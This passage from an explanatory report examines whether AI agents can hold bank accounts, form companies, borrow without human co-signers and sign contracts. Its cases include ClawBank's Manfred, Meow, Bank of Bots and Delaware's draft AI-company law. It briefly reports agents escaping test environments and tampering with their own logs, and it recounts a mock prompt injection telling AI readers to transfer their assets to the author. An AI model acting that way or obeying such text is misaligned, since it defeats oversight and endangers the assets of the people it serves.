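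She also couldn't avoid the checks by opening an account for the AI without a company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *31 CFR 1020.100 Definitions*, when someone opens an account for a child, or for a group that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the bank's customer is the individual who opens it. An AI would presumably be treated like the club, so she would be the customer.

### The case of Manfred

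On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a start-up that offers legal and financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had set up a company on its own. The agent reportedly had an employer identification number, a federally insured bank account and a crypto wallet. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, said that, as far as the company knew, no AI agent had done this before (Griffin 2026, *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*).

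*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), published by BlockEden.xyz, gives the fullest account. BlockEden.xyz sells infrastructure for blockchain applications and hopes that agents will become customers. It reports that Manfred filled in the tax form on the IRS website, received its EIN within seconds, and opened the account. It also reports that no human signed the founding documents, typed the answers or made a phone call.

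These statements come from ClawBank, directly or at second hand. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* wrote that Manfred had "purportedly" formed a business. In July, Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian* still presented the "first" as ClawBank's claim. The state registration, the tax form and the certificate that somebody gave the bank would settle most of the matter. State registrations are generally public, but BlockEden.xyz names neither the state nor the bank, and it does not know whom the tax form lists as the responsible party.

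The accounts also differ on what kind of company Manfred formed. Conder spoke of a corporation, while BlockEden.xyz describes an LLC with a single controller. The difference matters because a corporation usually has a board of directors, and in Delaware, for example, directors must be human. An LLC does not need a board, which is why most schemes for AI-run companies use an LLC.

BlockEden.xyz itself points out the larger problem. The IRS will not knowingly issue a tax number to a company with no human responsible party. Either ClawBank named a human, in which case Manfred is not the controller on record, or the form contained something the IRS would regard as inaccurate. The bank account raises the same difficulty, since Manfred has no passport or date of birth. (BlockEden.xyz raises a further problem with the duty to report owners to the government, but the Treasury had already lifted that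 duty for American companies in 2025.)

It seems much more likely that a human's name is on both documents. ClawBank's statement that ownership and tax rules still apply "where required" fits this. Manfred would then have done clerical work, and the company would belong to Conder or someone he chose.

It is also unclear what "on its own" covered. Conder says Manfred "initiated" the process, but an agent that a developer builds to demonstrate company formation didn't come up with the idea the way the shop manager came up with hers. When two ClawBank agents later struck a deal over a logo, they chose the logo themselves, but Conder said he had given them the single goal of finding another legal entity and buying or selling something.

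ClawBank has answered only one of the four questions, the one about who decides, and only in part. The company is legally bound by its contracts, as any company would be. Somebody paid for the registration and the computing and would bear the first loss, although BlockEden.xyz writes that Manfred has no "human treasury behind it". At the time of the announcement, the company had no reported revenue, and Manfred was due to start trading cryptocurrency by the end of May.

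### Accounts that agents operate for people

Meow, a financial technology company, offers something similar and is clearer about the human's part. In April 2026 an investor in Meow gave an agent a single prompt, and it read the instructions and worked through the account application. It stopped once, because a human had to sign off on the verification documents. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that the whole process took about a minute. The agent could then issue itself a card, pay suppliers by wire and send invoices.

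Archetype, an investor in Meow, calls the product a breakthrough but says the agent "isn't the legal account holder". American banking law requires the holder to be the human or the verified company, and Archetype does not expect this to change soon.

Meow added company formation in May. An agent can now set up an LLC or a corporation in any state, open the company's account and issue its first card in one conversation. "Each agent gets to be a real business now", writes Arvanaghi (2026) in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*. According to the same article, the agent cannot move money on its own by default. The user decides whether it may send wires and sets per-payment and daily limits, and sensitive actions go through a secure link outside the chat.

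A coat shop could already run this way, with the agent choosing the coats and paying the wholesaler up to, say, $5,000 a day. As with the agent that replaced the shop manager, the only change would be who makes the decisions.

Manfred and a Meow agent probably have much the same legal status. They differ mostly in how their makers describe them, so a forecaster who counts Manfred as the first AI with a bank account should have a reason not to count every Meow customer's agent too.

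### Crypto wallets

A crypto wallet is the only kind of account an AI can hold without any human's identity, so holding one is very weak evidence of general intelligence. A wallet is essentially two numbers: a secret key, which a program picks at random, and a public address, which the program calculates from the key. To move money, the holder signs a message with the key. The network checks that the signature matches the address and that the address has enough funds, but it can't check whether a person, a company or a simple program made the signature.

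Any programmer has been able to give a simple script a wallet since Bitcoin began in 2009. In February 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released a tool to "give any agent a wallet". The crypto critic Molly White replied in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material* with a mock instruction telling any AI that read her post that it would get the highest return by transferring all its assets to her. The weakness she joked about is real. A stranger's cleverly worded message can trick an agent that holds its own key into giving away everything, and the agent has no bank to help recover the money.

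Holding the key is also different from owning the money. If the shop owner puts $10,000 into a wallet and only her agent has the key, she probably still owns the $10,000, but she can't get at it. A court could order the agent's operator, but not the software, to hand it over.

The identity checks return when an AI has to pay a landlord or wholesaler who wants dollars in a bank, because someone with an account has to make the payment. Lenders may ask for the checks even when the money stays in crypto, as in the Bank of Bots loan that The Paypers reported.

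### Companies without people

All of these arrangements leave a human or a human-owned company behind the AI, and a few lawyers have looked for ways to remove the human. Lawrence Solum considered legal rights for software as early as 1992, when he asked in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* whether an AI could serve as a trustee. More recent proposals would give software control of a company, which is already a legal person, without changing the software's own legal status.

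In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already let a program control a company that has no human owner. Suppose a woman forms an LLC and is its only member. She adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's internal rulebook, that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. Then she resigns her membership. If the company survives her departure, it can own property, sign contracts and sue, and no human owns or runs it. The program controls the company without having any legal rights of its own.

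The argument works only if the company can survive without a member. In many states, an LLC dissolves after about 90 days without one. Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override this in some states, and a variant uses two companies that own each other, so that neither lacks a member. Critics reply that legislators never meant to create ownerless companies and that judges would not read the statutes that way. No court seems to have tested the argument.

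Even if Bayern is right about state law, the company he describes would run into the federal rules. It could truthfully tell a bank that nobody owns 25 percent of it, but it would have no individual to name as the person in control. The founder could open the account and then resign, but she would have to notify the IRS of a new responsible party within 60 days, and the bank would have to check again if it learned that she had left. Such a company might last for a while, but its independence would be weak because it would depend on nobody looking closely.

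John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, a company that turns legal rules into software, co-wrote a 2023 paper in *Science*. It argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI from running a company, according to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026). This July, Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, proposed a new kind of company designed for AIs to run, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

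### Delaware's draft law

An AI agent would manage an AIC, which would need no directors, executives or employees. The AIC could make contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. Unlike Bayern's company, it would need a member, either a human or another company, to provide the starting money and keep it adequately funded. The member would owe the AIC's debts only if the member failed to fund it properly or used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the Canadian law firm Fasken, describes the safeguards. AICs would operate only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial that runs for 30 months, with most individual tests limited to 24. A committee of state officials would decide who gets in. Each AIC would have to hold a minimum amount of capital, tell business partners that they are dealing with an autonomous entity, check its actions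 against built-in limits, and log them. The law would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it.

The draft, as quoted in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, lets an AIC pursue any lawful purpose "except for the business of banking". Delaware's ordinary LLC law contains much the same exception, so the restriction isn't specific to AI. It would prevent an AIC from being a bank, but not from being a bank's customer.

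Opening an account could still be awkward, because Delaware cannot change the federal rules. A human member would own the whole company, so the bank could list her as its owner. But the bank must also list a senior official responsible for running the company, and an AIC is meant not to have one. In practice the bank would probably list the member or one of her employees, even though the law governing the company puts the AI in charge.

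Suppose an AIC with $50,000 runs the coat shop, and its agent makes the $240,000 ordering mistake described earlier. The company pays what it can, the wholesaler loses at least $190,000, and the member owes nothing more if $50,000 counted as adequate funding. A human's company could also go bankrupt this way, but Fasken reports critics' reply that fear of losing money is only part of what keeps businesses honest. A human manager can also lose her job or reputation or go to prison, and she has a conscience. An AI manager faces none of those penalties, and the member may not have known about the order.

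David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said the proposal "seems like a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that there is no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies could cause, and that the state has said little about which ones it would admit. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define who is liable when something goes wrong. The draft does this, but the people an AIC harms would bear most of the losses above the company's capital.

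Another weakness is that inspectors would rely on logs kept by the agent itself. AI agents have broken out of test environments this year and tampered with records. Patrick Callahan, who chairs Delaware's AI sandbox subcommittee, responded that those were technical sandboxes, whereas the state's would be a legal framework. He is right about the difference, but an agent in a legal sandbox could still alter its logs.

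Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes a more general objection to any law that gives AI entities limited liability. His argument, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), starts from how cheap such entities are to create. Suppose a man runs 100 shops with AI agents and has $1 million in capital. If one company owns all the shops and an agent causes $300,000 of damage, the victims can collect in full. If he puts each shop into its own company with $10,000, they can collect only $10,000. A capital requirement for each company doesn't help much when the owner chooses the number of companies. Meow already advertises a separate LLC for every agent, partly because "the blast radius stays small", though this limits only the owner's losses.

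Zucca also notes that the companies may all run on the same model. A defect in it could cause harm in all 100 shops in the same week, so the losses would not average out as they do across ordinary businesses. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure that comes once in 300 years is rarer than that, so the rule gives nobody much reason to prevent it. Zucca thinks limited liability could still work if courts combined the liability of companies under common control, and if the developers of the models had to pay for harm from defects and hold capital for it. Delaware's draft, as Fasken and WHYY describe it, relies instead on the capital of each AIC. That may be tolerable in a small trial where officials choose the participants, but it would be a bad basis for millions of companies.

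Delaware's legislature can take up the bill when it returns in January 2027. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have gone the opposite way, passing laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI. On their face these laws concern the software. They don't obviously stop an AI from managing an LLC, because the LLC is the legal person. They would matter more if somebody asked a court to let an AI own property directly.

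### What a new law would show about AI

The previous section used illustrative probabilities of 0.9 that an AI would open an account if AGI has arrived and 0.6 if it hasn't. Meow's agents suggest that 0.6 was too low for the weakest version of the event, in which an agent does the paperwork and a human supplies the identity. Filling in forms for a minute does not take general intelligence. If the probabilities are closer to 0.99 and 0.95, the likelihood ratio is about 1.04, and news of such an account would raise a 20 percent estimate that AGI has arrived to about 21 percent.

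Present rules forbid the stronger version, an account with no human name behind it, so its absence is not evidence about AI's abilities, as the previous section explained. If the Treasury dropped the requirement to name a person in control, some start-up would probably announce such an account within weeks, using the same models that had been ineligible the month before. A company's registration as an AIC would be no better as evidence. Delaware could make the first one possible in 2027 and abolish the category three years later by letting the law expire, but neither legal change would make AI more or less able.

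The passage of an AIC law may be some evidence that agents have improved, since lawmakers may be responding to what AI can do. Nobody drafted AIC bills in 2015, and Delaware's governor defends the state's bill by saying of AI-run companies that "it is coming". But Delaware also has financial reasons to pass it. Company fees and taxes bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Texas and Nevada have been luring companies away. According to Fasken, the Secretary of State has indicated that the income from AICs is part of the rationale. Delaware might well pass the bill even if the agents were mediocre.

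The sandbox might be more informative once it was running. An AIC would have to log what its agent did, and the state would know how many had entered, so it could count the failures. If 40 companies entered and 35 went bankrupt within a year, the bankruptcies would be more informative about the agents than the 40 registrations, provided that the state published the results and could trust the logs.

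## What would it take for an AI to get credit without a human co-signer?

A lender would have to risk its money on an AI's performance when no human has promised to repay. Because software isn't a legal person, the borrower would for now have to be a company that an AI runs. Some lenders already lend to companies without a human guarantor, so the hard part is finding a case in which the lender is relying on the AI.

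### What a lender looks at

Suppose the woman who left her job to open a coat shop asks a bank to lend the shop $50,000. The bank tries to judge whether the shop will earn enough to repay, whether she will pay when she could get away with not paying, and what it could seize if she doesn't. It looks at past sales, existing debts and her credit history, and may want collateral, such as the shop's stock or a van. Underwriting is the process of assessing a loan this way and setting its price.

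If the shop belongs to an LLC, only the LLC owes the money, so the bank will probably ask her for a personal guarantee, a promise to repay the loan herself if the company can't. This makes her the co-signer. The bank then has recourse to her, meaning it can pursue her savings and perhaps her house. The guarantee also gives her a reason not to pay herself a large bonus in the shop's last month and let the company fail. And because she knows more about the shop's prospects than the bank does, her willingness to sign is some evidence that she expects the shop to repay the loan.

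Small companies often borrow this way. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) draws on a survey of American firms with fewer than 500 employees. Of those with debt, 59 percent had given a personal guarantee, 51 percent had pledged business assets, and 38 percent had pledged the owners' personal assets. Many had done more than one, and 14 percent had done none. The survey was not a random sample, but it suggests that borrowing without a personal guarantee is fairly common, while borrowing without a guarantee or collateral is unusual even for companies that humans run.

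Government-backed loans are stricter. Under the eCFR's *Loan conditions*, the Small Business Administration normally requires everyone who owns at least 20 percent of a company to guarantee its loan, and can ask others to sign too. A person who was the only member of one of Delaware's proposed AI-run companies would therefore have to guarantee such a loan, even if the AI made every decision.

### The break-even rate

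A short calculation shows how much a co-signer is worth to a lender. For each dollar lent for a year, the lender breaks even when

(1 − p)(1 + r) + pR = 1 + f

Here p is the chance that the borrower defaults, r is the interest rate, R is the share of the loan that the lender recovers after a default, and f is the lender's own cost of obtaining the money. The left side is what the lender can expect to get back, and the right side is what the dollar cost it. Solving for the interest rate gives

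r = (1 + f − pR) / (1 − p) − 1

The figures in this table are illustrative and assume that the lender's money costs it 5 percent a year.

| Borrower | Chance of default | Share recovered | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small firm | 3% | 40% | 7% |
| Untested AI agent | 40% | 0% | 75% |
| Same agent with a co-signer | 40% | 90% | 15% |

To see where the 75 percent comes from, suppose a lender lends $1,000 to each of 100 untested agents and needs $105,000 back. If 40 of the agents pay nothing, the other 60 have to pay $1,750 each. If each agent has a co-signer who covers 90 percent of the loan when the agent defaults, the co-signers pay $36,000 for the 40 defaults, and the other 60 agents have to pay only $1,150 each.

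The gap of 60 percentage points between the two rates measures how much the lender relies on the human. Without a co-signer, the agent would have to cut its chance of default from 40 percent to below 9 percent to get the 15 percent rate. To borrow at 7 percent like the ordinary firm, it would need a chance of default below 1.9 percent. The firm gets that rate with a 3 percent chance of default because the lender can seize some of its assets, while the agent has none to seize.

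In practice a lender probably wouldn't offer the 75 percent loan. Careful borrowers would turn it down, and the people who accepted would include those who never meant to repay. The higher rate would raise the chance of default, which would raise the rate again. Many jurisdictions also cap interest rates. So when the formula gives a very high rate, lenders usually refuse the applicant.

An insurer could take the co-signer's place, but someone would still have to pay for the risk. Suppose an insurer covers 90 percent of each loan and collects its fee at the end, from the agents that repay. On these numbers it would have to charge them 60 percent of the loan. Added to the lender's 15 percent, that makes 75 percent again. A co-signer who knows the agent well can do better than the insurer because she can step in before the agent wastes the money.

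The break-even interest rate also depends on the length of the loan. Estevez (2026), *Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting*, a paper from the crypto lending company Divine Research, derives a simpler rate for a lender that recovers nothing after a default and has no funding cost. The rate is p / ((1 − p)T), where T is the length of the loan in years. If an agent borrows $50 for a week and has a 2 percent chance of not repaying, the lender breaks even with a fee of about $1.02. That is a yearly rate of more than 100 percent, but an agent that earns $10 with the money still gains by paying it. Small, short loans are therefore a natural starting point for lending to agents.

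### The Bank of Bots loan

Bank of Bots described the loan mentioned earlier as the first to an AI agent. According to FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026), the agent verified its identity with a "passport", a digital credential linked to a secret key, and its human operator separately passed the usual identity checks. As with a crypto wallet, the key doesn't show what kind of program is using it.

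Bank of Bots gives each agent a credit score, the BOB Score, based on the payments it can prove it has made. The inputs include payment volume, variety of trading partners, account age and past repayments. The agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its key, and received the money in a wallet it controlled. The loan was paid in USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to be worth one dollar. No human took part during the application, signing or payout, and the agent was supposed to spend and repay the loan by itself.

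FF News and The Paypers do not report the loan's amount, interest rate or length, or any record of repayment. They also don't report whether Bank of Bots can collect from the operator if the agent fails to pay, which is the most important detail for this milestone. Their accounts are consistent with a $20 loan that the operator must repay if the agent doesn't.

Some details suggest that the human operator mattered. According to FF News, the lender relied only "partially" on the agent's own payment history. The article doesn't specify what else the lender relied on, but it might have been the operator's finances. It also describes the product as a way for operators to "extend credit to their agents", which sounds as if the operator may be taking the risk.

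The agent's signature doesn't settle who owes the money. If the agent signed on the operator's behalf, the operator is the borrower, which binds a human or a human's company even more directly than co-signing would. If the agreement binds nobody, Bank of Bots has no one to sue and can only hope to be repaid.

The company's instructions for agents, on ClawHub's *Bank of Bots* page, describe something closer to a spending limit than a loan. The score, from 0 to 100, puts an agent in one of four tiers. An agent scoring 80 or more can spend one and a half times its normal limit, while one below 45 can still spend 60 percent of it. The operator sets the normal limit and can freeze the agent's spending with a kill switch. The instructions include commands for making payments and checking the score but none for applying for a loan, so the loan may have come through a separate process.

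The score could also be easy to inflate. An operator can create extra agents with a single command, and might have 20 of them pay one another to build up volume and a variety of trading partners. Any lender using such a score would need a way to catch this, and Bank of Bots may have one.

The loan was also the centrepiece of the company's launch, so it resembles the earlier case of a lender that wants the headline "first loan to an AI". If such a loan had a probability of 0.9 if AGI had arrived and 0.8 if it had not, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, and the loan would raise a 20 percent estimate that AGI has arrived to about 22 percent.

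In *Why Agents Shouldn't Borrow Money*, an AI agent named George (2026) describes asking Clawloan, which offers agents credit without collateral, for a loan in February. The request failed with a server error. The lending pool held $71, four agents had registered, and nobody had ever received a loan.

Clawloan's advertised terms also show how hard it is to let agents build a credit record. A new agent can borrow $10 to $50, and one that has repaid at least five loans can borrow $100 to $500. A swindler could have an agent repay five loans of $50, then take $500 and disappear. Estevez proves that this strategy is unprofitable if the borrower has paid at least as much in interest as it has gained in extra credit. Here the extra credit is up to $450, so the interest would have to be $90 on each $50 loan. A lender can raise limits much more slowly, but then an honest agent needs a very long time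 to qualify for a useful amount.

### Loans that fit the wording

Any program can already borrow without a human co-signer by putting up enough collateral. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey, describes crypto lending pools that require borrowers to deposit more than they borrow. An agent might deposit $1,500 in one cryptocurrency and borrow $1,000 in another. If the deposit loses too much value, the pool's software allows others to sell it to pay off the loan.

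In the formula, the lender recovers everything it is owed, including the cost of its money, so the break-even rate is 5 percent whatever the chance of default. The lender therefore has no reason to assess the borrower's ability. According to the survey, an agent has to track prices, interest and the level at which it would lose its deposit. This takes some skill, but the skill helps the agent keep the loan, not get it. *Agent Credit*, by aaronjmars, presents a tool for borrowing from one of these pools, Aave, as "the first credit line for agents", but somebody, usually the agent's owner, still has to provide the deposit.

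Requiring that the loan be unsecured isn't enough, because flash loans are unsecured too. In a flash loan, a program borrows money, uses it and repays it within a single blockchain transaction, a bundle of steps that the network carries out completely or not at all. For example, a program could borrow $1 million, buy a token on one exchange, sell it on another for $1,002,000, and repay the loan with a small fee. If the program doesn't repay, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. The chance of default is therefore practically zero, so the lender needs no collateral, identity checks or co-signer. A flash loan fits the wording of the milestone almost perfectly, but it doesn't require the lender to trust the borrower.

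Company cards are a harder case. Some American card companies issue cards to businesses without a personal guarantee and set the limit mostly by the cash in the company's account. Suppose an AI runs an LLC with $100,000 in the bank, and the LLC gets a card with a $10,000 limit. One could fairly report that an AI-run company had obtained unsecured credit without a co-signer. But the card company can watch the balance and cut the limit within a day, and it would probably have issued the same card to the LLC regardless of who, if anyone, ran it. A useful test is whether the lender's decision depended on who was in charge.

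ClearScore, a British company that helps people compare credit offers, has an AI assistant that does much of the work of getting credit, but the human is the borrower. The assistant, Caisey, can review a customer's finances, show which products she qualifies for and open an application. The Paypers reports that customers in a private trial have completed the first applications, for credit cards from Lloyds Banking Group. ClearScore plans to offer the service to more of its 27 million users in stages over December and January.

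The assistant follows ClearScore's *Agentic Credit Broking Protocol*, which Wiggins (2026) announced in April in *New standard for AI agents to present eligible credit offers*. Under the protocol, the AI talks with the customer, the broker is legally responsible for the process, and the lender makes the decision. At certain points the application stops until the customer explicitly consents, and the AI may not infer her consent from the conversation. Lloyds assesses her with its own scoring system, and she owes the money.

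ClearScore also expects some agents to act on a standing mandate when the user isn't there, for example by applying for a card while the user is asleep. No human would be involved at that moment, as in the Bank of Bots loan, but a human would owe the whole debt. People may be slow to allow this. In a survey of 2,304 American consumers for PYMNTS's *Giving AI Credit*, 63 percent said they would let an agent compare credit offers, but only 49 percent would let it submit an application, even with their final approval.

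### Can a lender underwrite an agent?

Even if the law allowed an AI to owe money, a lender would have trouble lending to one, because it would lack much of what makes human borrowers predictable.

One problem is that an agent has little to lose by defaulting. A person who defaults may lose their house, and the default stays on their credit record for years. George, the agent that tried to borrow from Clawloan, concedes that it has no house or car and offers its reputation instead, arguing that for an agent "losing trust is worse than losing money". *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a formal version in which an agent pledges a reputation score as collateral and loses part of the score if it defaults.

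Reputation can secure a loan only if it is worth more to the agent than the loan. Suppose an agent's reputation brings in $100 a month of extra business for a year, and the agent can borrow $5,000. The reputation is worth about $1,200, so the agent gains by defaulting. The lender also can't sell a ruined reputation to get its money back, so its recovery, R, is zero.

Human-run companies raise the same problem, since nobody can imprison an LLC. Lenders have mostly dealt with this by asking for collateral or a human signer. This supports the view that a borrower that can't be punished needs a co-signer, although lenders do make exceptions, since 14 percent of firms provided neither.

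A more promising reply is to remove the temptation to default. George suggests lending for a particular task instead of handing over cash. Suppose an agent has a job worth $400 but needs $50 of computing to do it. The lender pays the computing company directly, and the client pays the lender, which takes what it is owed and passes the rest to the agent. The agent never holds money it owes the lender, so the lender only has to judge whether it will finish the job. This makes the loan better evidence of the agent's ability, but only its ability to do that one job.

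Another problem is identifying the borrower. Estevez points out that a defaulter can come back under a new name, and an agent can create one with almost no effort. According to its Product Hunt pitch, Fibor, an agent credit network still in testing, is considering a permanent ban after a single default. That would be harsh for a human but would hardly matter to an agent that can open a new account within a minute.

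*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of AI identity. "Thin" identity ties an AI's actions to a responsible human, much as banks' identity checks do. "Thick" identity picks out the AI itself as a lasting unit with stable goals. In the paper's example, a man lets an AI improve his home internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' AIs. Months later, the FBI arrives because one of these AIs has used a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and it is unclear how many separate ones there ever were.

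When a human co-signs an AI agent's loan, the lender needs only thin identity, a link between the agent and the person responsible for it, because it can collect from that person regardless of what the agent is. Without a co-signer, the lender also needs thick identity, a way to tell whether the agent is still the same borrower over time. If an agent borrows $50,000 and its operator then changes the underlying model, erases its memory and gives it new instructions, it is unclear whether the borrower is still the same.

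Arbel and colleagues propose lending to an "A-corp", a company that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and apply for loans, and a secret digital certificate would show which actions are its own. The AIs running it would need its money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have reason to avoid losing them. Companies that handed control to careless or dishonest AIs would run out of money, so over time the surviving companies would tend to have coherent goals.

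This settles who owes the money, as any company does. It is less clear that it establishes trust, because the selection works only over time.

The first lenders would pay for that selection, because each badly run company that fails would leave a loan unpaid. Like the coat shop's owner, an A-corp's human owner could also take out the cash before the company failed, so lenders would have the same reason to ask the owner for a guarantee.

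Estevez's own solution is to let new borrowers in only through sponsors. Suppose a woman with a credit limit of $10,000 passes $2,000 of it to an agent, which passes $500 of that to a second agent. Together, the three can still borrow only $10,000, however many names they invent. If the second agent defaults on $500, the lending pool loses the money, and the total that the three can borrow falls to $9,500. The sponsors vouch for the borrower with part of their own credit limits, but unlike co-signers, they don't repay the loan. Estevez assumes that every chain of sponsors starts with somebody highly creditworthy. If that first sponsor is human, the agent is still borrowing on a human's credit.

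Lenders would also depend on whoever keeps the agent running. Most capable agents run on a model that belongs to another company, which can retire it, raise its price or suspend the account. The operator can also switch the agent off. FF News notes that an agent with an empty wallet stops working even if profitable jobs are waiting, so it can't work its way out of debt.

This seems the easiest of the problems to manage. Banks lend to coat shops, which depend on their landlords and electricity suppliers. A lender could insist that the agent pay for a year's computing in advance, or that it use a model with downloadable weights, which no company can take back from someone who has a copy. It could also require the operator to keep the agent running until it has repaid the loan, although that would bring a human promise back into the contract.

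### Estimating the chance of default

The 40 percent in the table was a guess, and insurers don't yet have a much better way to estimate such a number. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) says that nobody has clearly assigned or priced the losses that agents cause. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that agents' abilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability, which makes them harder to insure. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, and an agent may act differently if the same situation recurs.

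Fortune (2025) described a start-up called AIUC that wants to combine insurance for agents with audits and a safety standard. But an underwriter may still want collateral. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) simulates 5,000 jobs in which an underwriter can ask the business behind an agent to post collateral. If the business refuses and the client goes ahead anyway, the client has no cover for any loss.

Agents do have one advantage over human borrowers, since a lender can test many copies of the same agent. To be 95 percent confident that an agent's chance of default is below 1.9 percent, the level at which it could borrow as cheaply as the ordinary firm, the lender would need to see about 160 loans in a row without a default. No human shopkeeper takes out that many loans, but 160 copies of an agent could each take out one in the same month.

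The calculation assumes that the loans are independent, but loans to copies of one agent are not, as Zucca warned about companies that run on one model. A good month for 160 copies may only mean that nothing exposed their shared weakness that month. Whenever the operator moves to a newer model, the lender also has to decide how much of the old record still counts.

### When a loan would be strong evidence

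A loan would be strong evidence if the lender could lose a substantial sum and had little to rely on except the AI's ability. The contract would have to bar the lender from collecting from the operator, the owner or any sponsor. The company couldn't hold much cash supplied by a human, and the AI would have to make the decisions. If the operator chose which coats to sell, the lender would be relying on a human who hadn't signed anything. The loan would also have to last long enough for things to go wrong, which for a coat shop means at least one winter.

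The interest rate would indicate how likely the lender thought the AI was to repay. If a lender pays 5 percent for its money and recovers nothing from defaults, it can charge 75 percent and break even when 40 percent of its borrowers default. If it charges 10 percent, it loses money unless fewer than 5 percent default. A loan at 10 percent would therefore suggest that the lender trusted the AI to repay, while a lender charging 75 percent might expect many of its borrowers to default.

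A large loan would be better evidence than a small one, because a lender could write off $500 as advertising but not $500,000. The evidence would be stronger still if several competing lenders made such loans after the novelty had worn off and published how many had defaulted. If an AI defaulted and the lender took the loss without pursuing the operator, that would show the loan had no co-signer.

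Even then, a lender only cares whether this particular business will repay. A program that is good at restocking vending machines and nothing else might get a loan at 10 percent interest. In the earlier example, an unsecured loan had a probability of 0.05 without AGI, which is probably too low for a business that simple. If the probability were 0.2, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2.5, and the loan would raise a 20 percent estimate that AGI has arrived to 38 percent instead of 71. Loans to the same AI for several unrelated businesses, at the rates a capable human manager would pay, would be much harder to explain without general ability.

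## Can an AI negotiate and sign a contract on its own?

AI agents can already negotiate contracts, and software was forming binding ones long before it could hold a conversation. But those contracts bind a person or a company, never the software. Reports that an AI has "signed a contract" often don't make clear whether it negotiated the terms, made the agreement binding, or took on obligations under it.

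Suppose the owner of the coat shop wants 300 coats at $80 each. She and the wholesaler may haggle for a week over the price, the delivery date and the cost of returns, but they have a contract once one of them makes a definite offer and the other accepts it. She then owes $24,000 and he owes 300 coats, and either can sue if the other breaks the contract. An AI could do all the haggling and send the acceptance for her, and she would still owe the $24,000.

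### Contracts that no human reads

A vending machine sells a drink without its owner knowing about the sale. By the 1990s, companies were using computers to place and fill large orders in much the same way. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, gives the example of a car maker whose computer automatically orders parts under preset conditions. The supplier's computer confirms the order and arranges the shipment without anyone at either company looking at it.

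Section 14 of the Act makes such a deal a valid contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to a message without an individual reviewing it. The Act is a template that states can turn into law. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it, and a federal law, the E-SIGN Act, also covers electronic transactions. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* uses the template's exact wording on contracts between electronic agents.

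A contract requires both sides to intend it, and a computer may not intend anything. The drafters replied to this objection in their official comments that the intention comes from the people who program and use the machine. For example, the owner of a vending machine intends to sell drinks when she fills it and plugs it in. The drafters treated the program as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

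The Act also defines a transaction as something that happens between "persons", and its list of persons includes individuals, companies and government agencies but not programs. So under the Act, software can form a contract without being a party to it.

The official comment to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) says that AI might one day let electronic agents act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. It does not explain what would change. The natural reading is that even a very clever program could still count as an electronic agent, since the comment does not change the definition of a person.

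Some lawyers think modern agents strain these rules. Bridget McCormack, who runs the American Arbitration Association, and David Hoffman, who criticised Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies, argue that the legal system is unprepared for AI agents because ideas such as assent, notice and intent become much harder to apply (Consumer Finance Monitor podcast, *Agentic Commerce Is Coming*, 2026).

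For example, the shop owner might tell an agent to "restock for winter", and the agent might accept a clause that lets the wholesaler raise the price after delivery. She never saw the clause and would have refused it. Under Section 14, she can't escape the contract merely because no human read it. But ordinary contract law still governs the terms, so she could argue that the clause was unfair or that she never had proper notice of it. McCormack and Hoffman are probably right that courts will see many such arguments, though most will be about what she agreed to rather than whether the agent was the one who agreed.

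### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

The United Nations has a newer template for national laws, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which its trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted in July 2024. It covers systems whose behaviour is not fully predictable. The accompanying guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality" (UNCITRAL, 2025). The drafters avoided the word "decision" in one article so as not to imply that a system has a will of its own.

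Under the Model Law, the parties can agree in advance who a system's actions will be attributed to. If they haven't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to take them. The guide lists factors that help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If the shop owner rents an agent from a software company and the agent orders coats for her shop, the order is hers, even if the software company runs the agent on its own computers. She may have a separate claim against the software company.

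An action is attributed to the same party even if its result was unexpected. However, the Model Law includes an optional article that countries can adopt to prevent the other side from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

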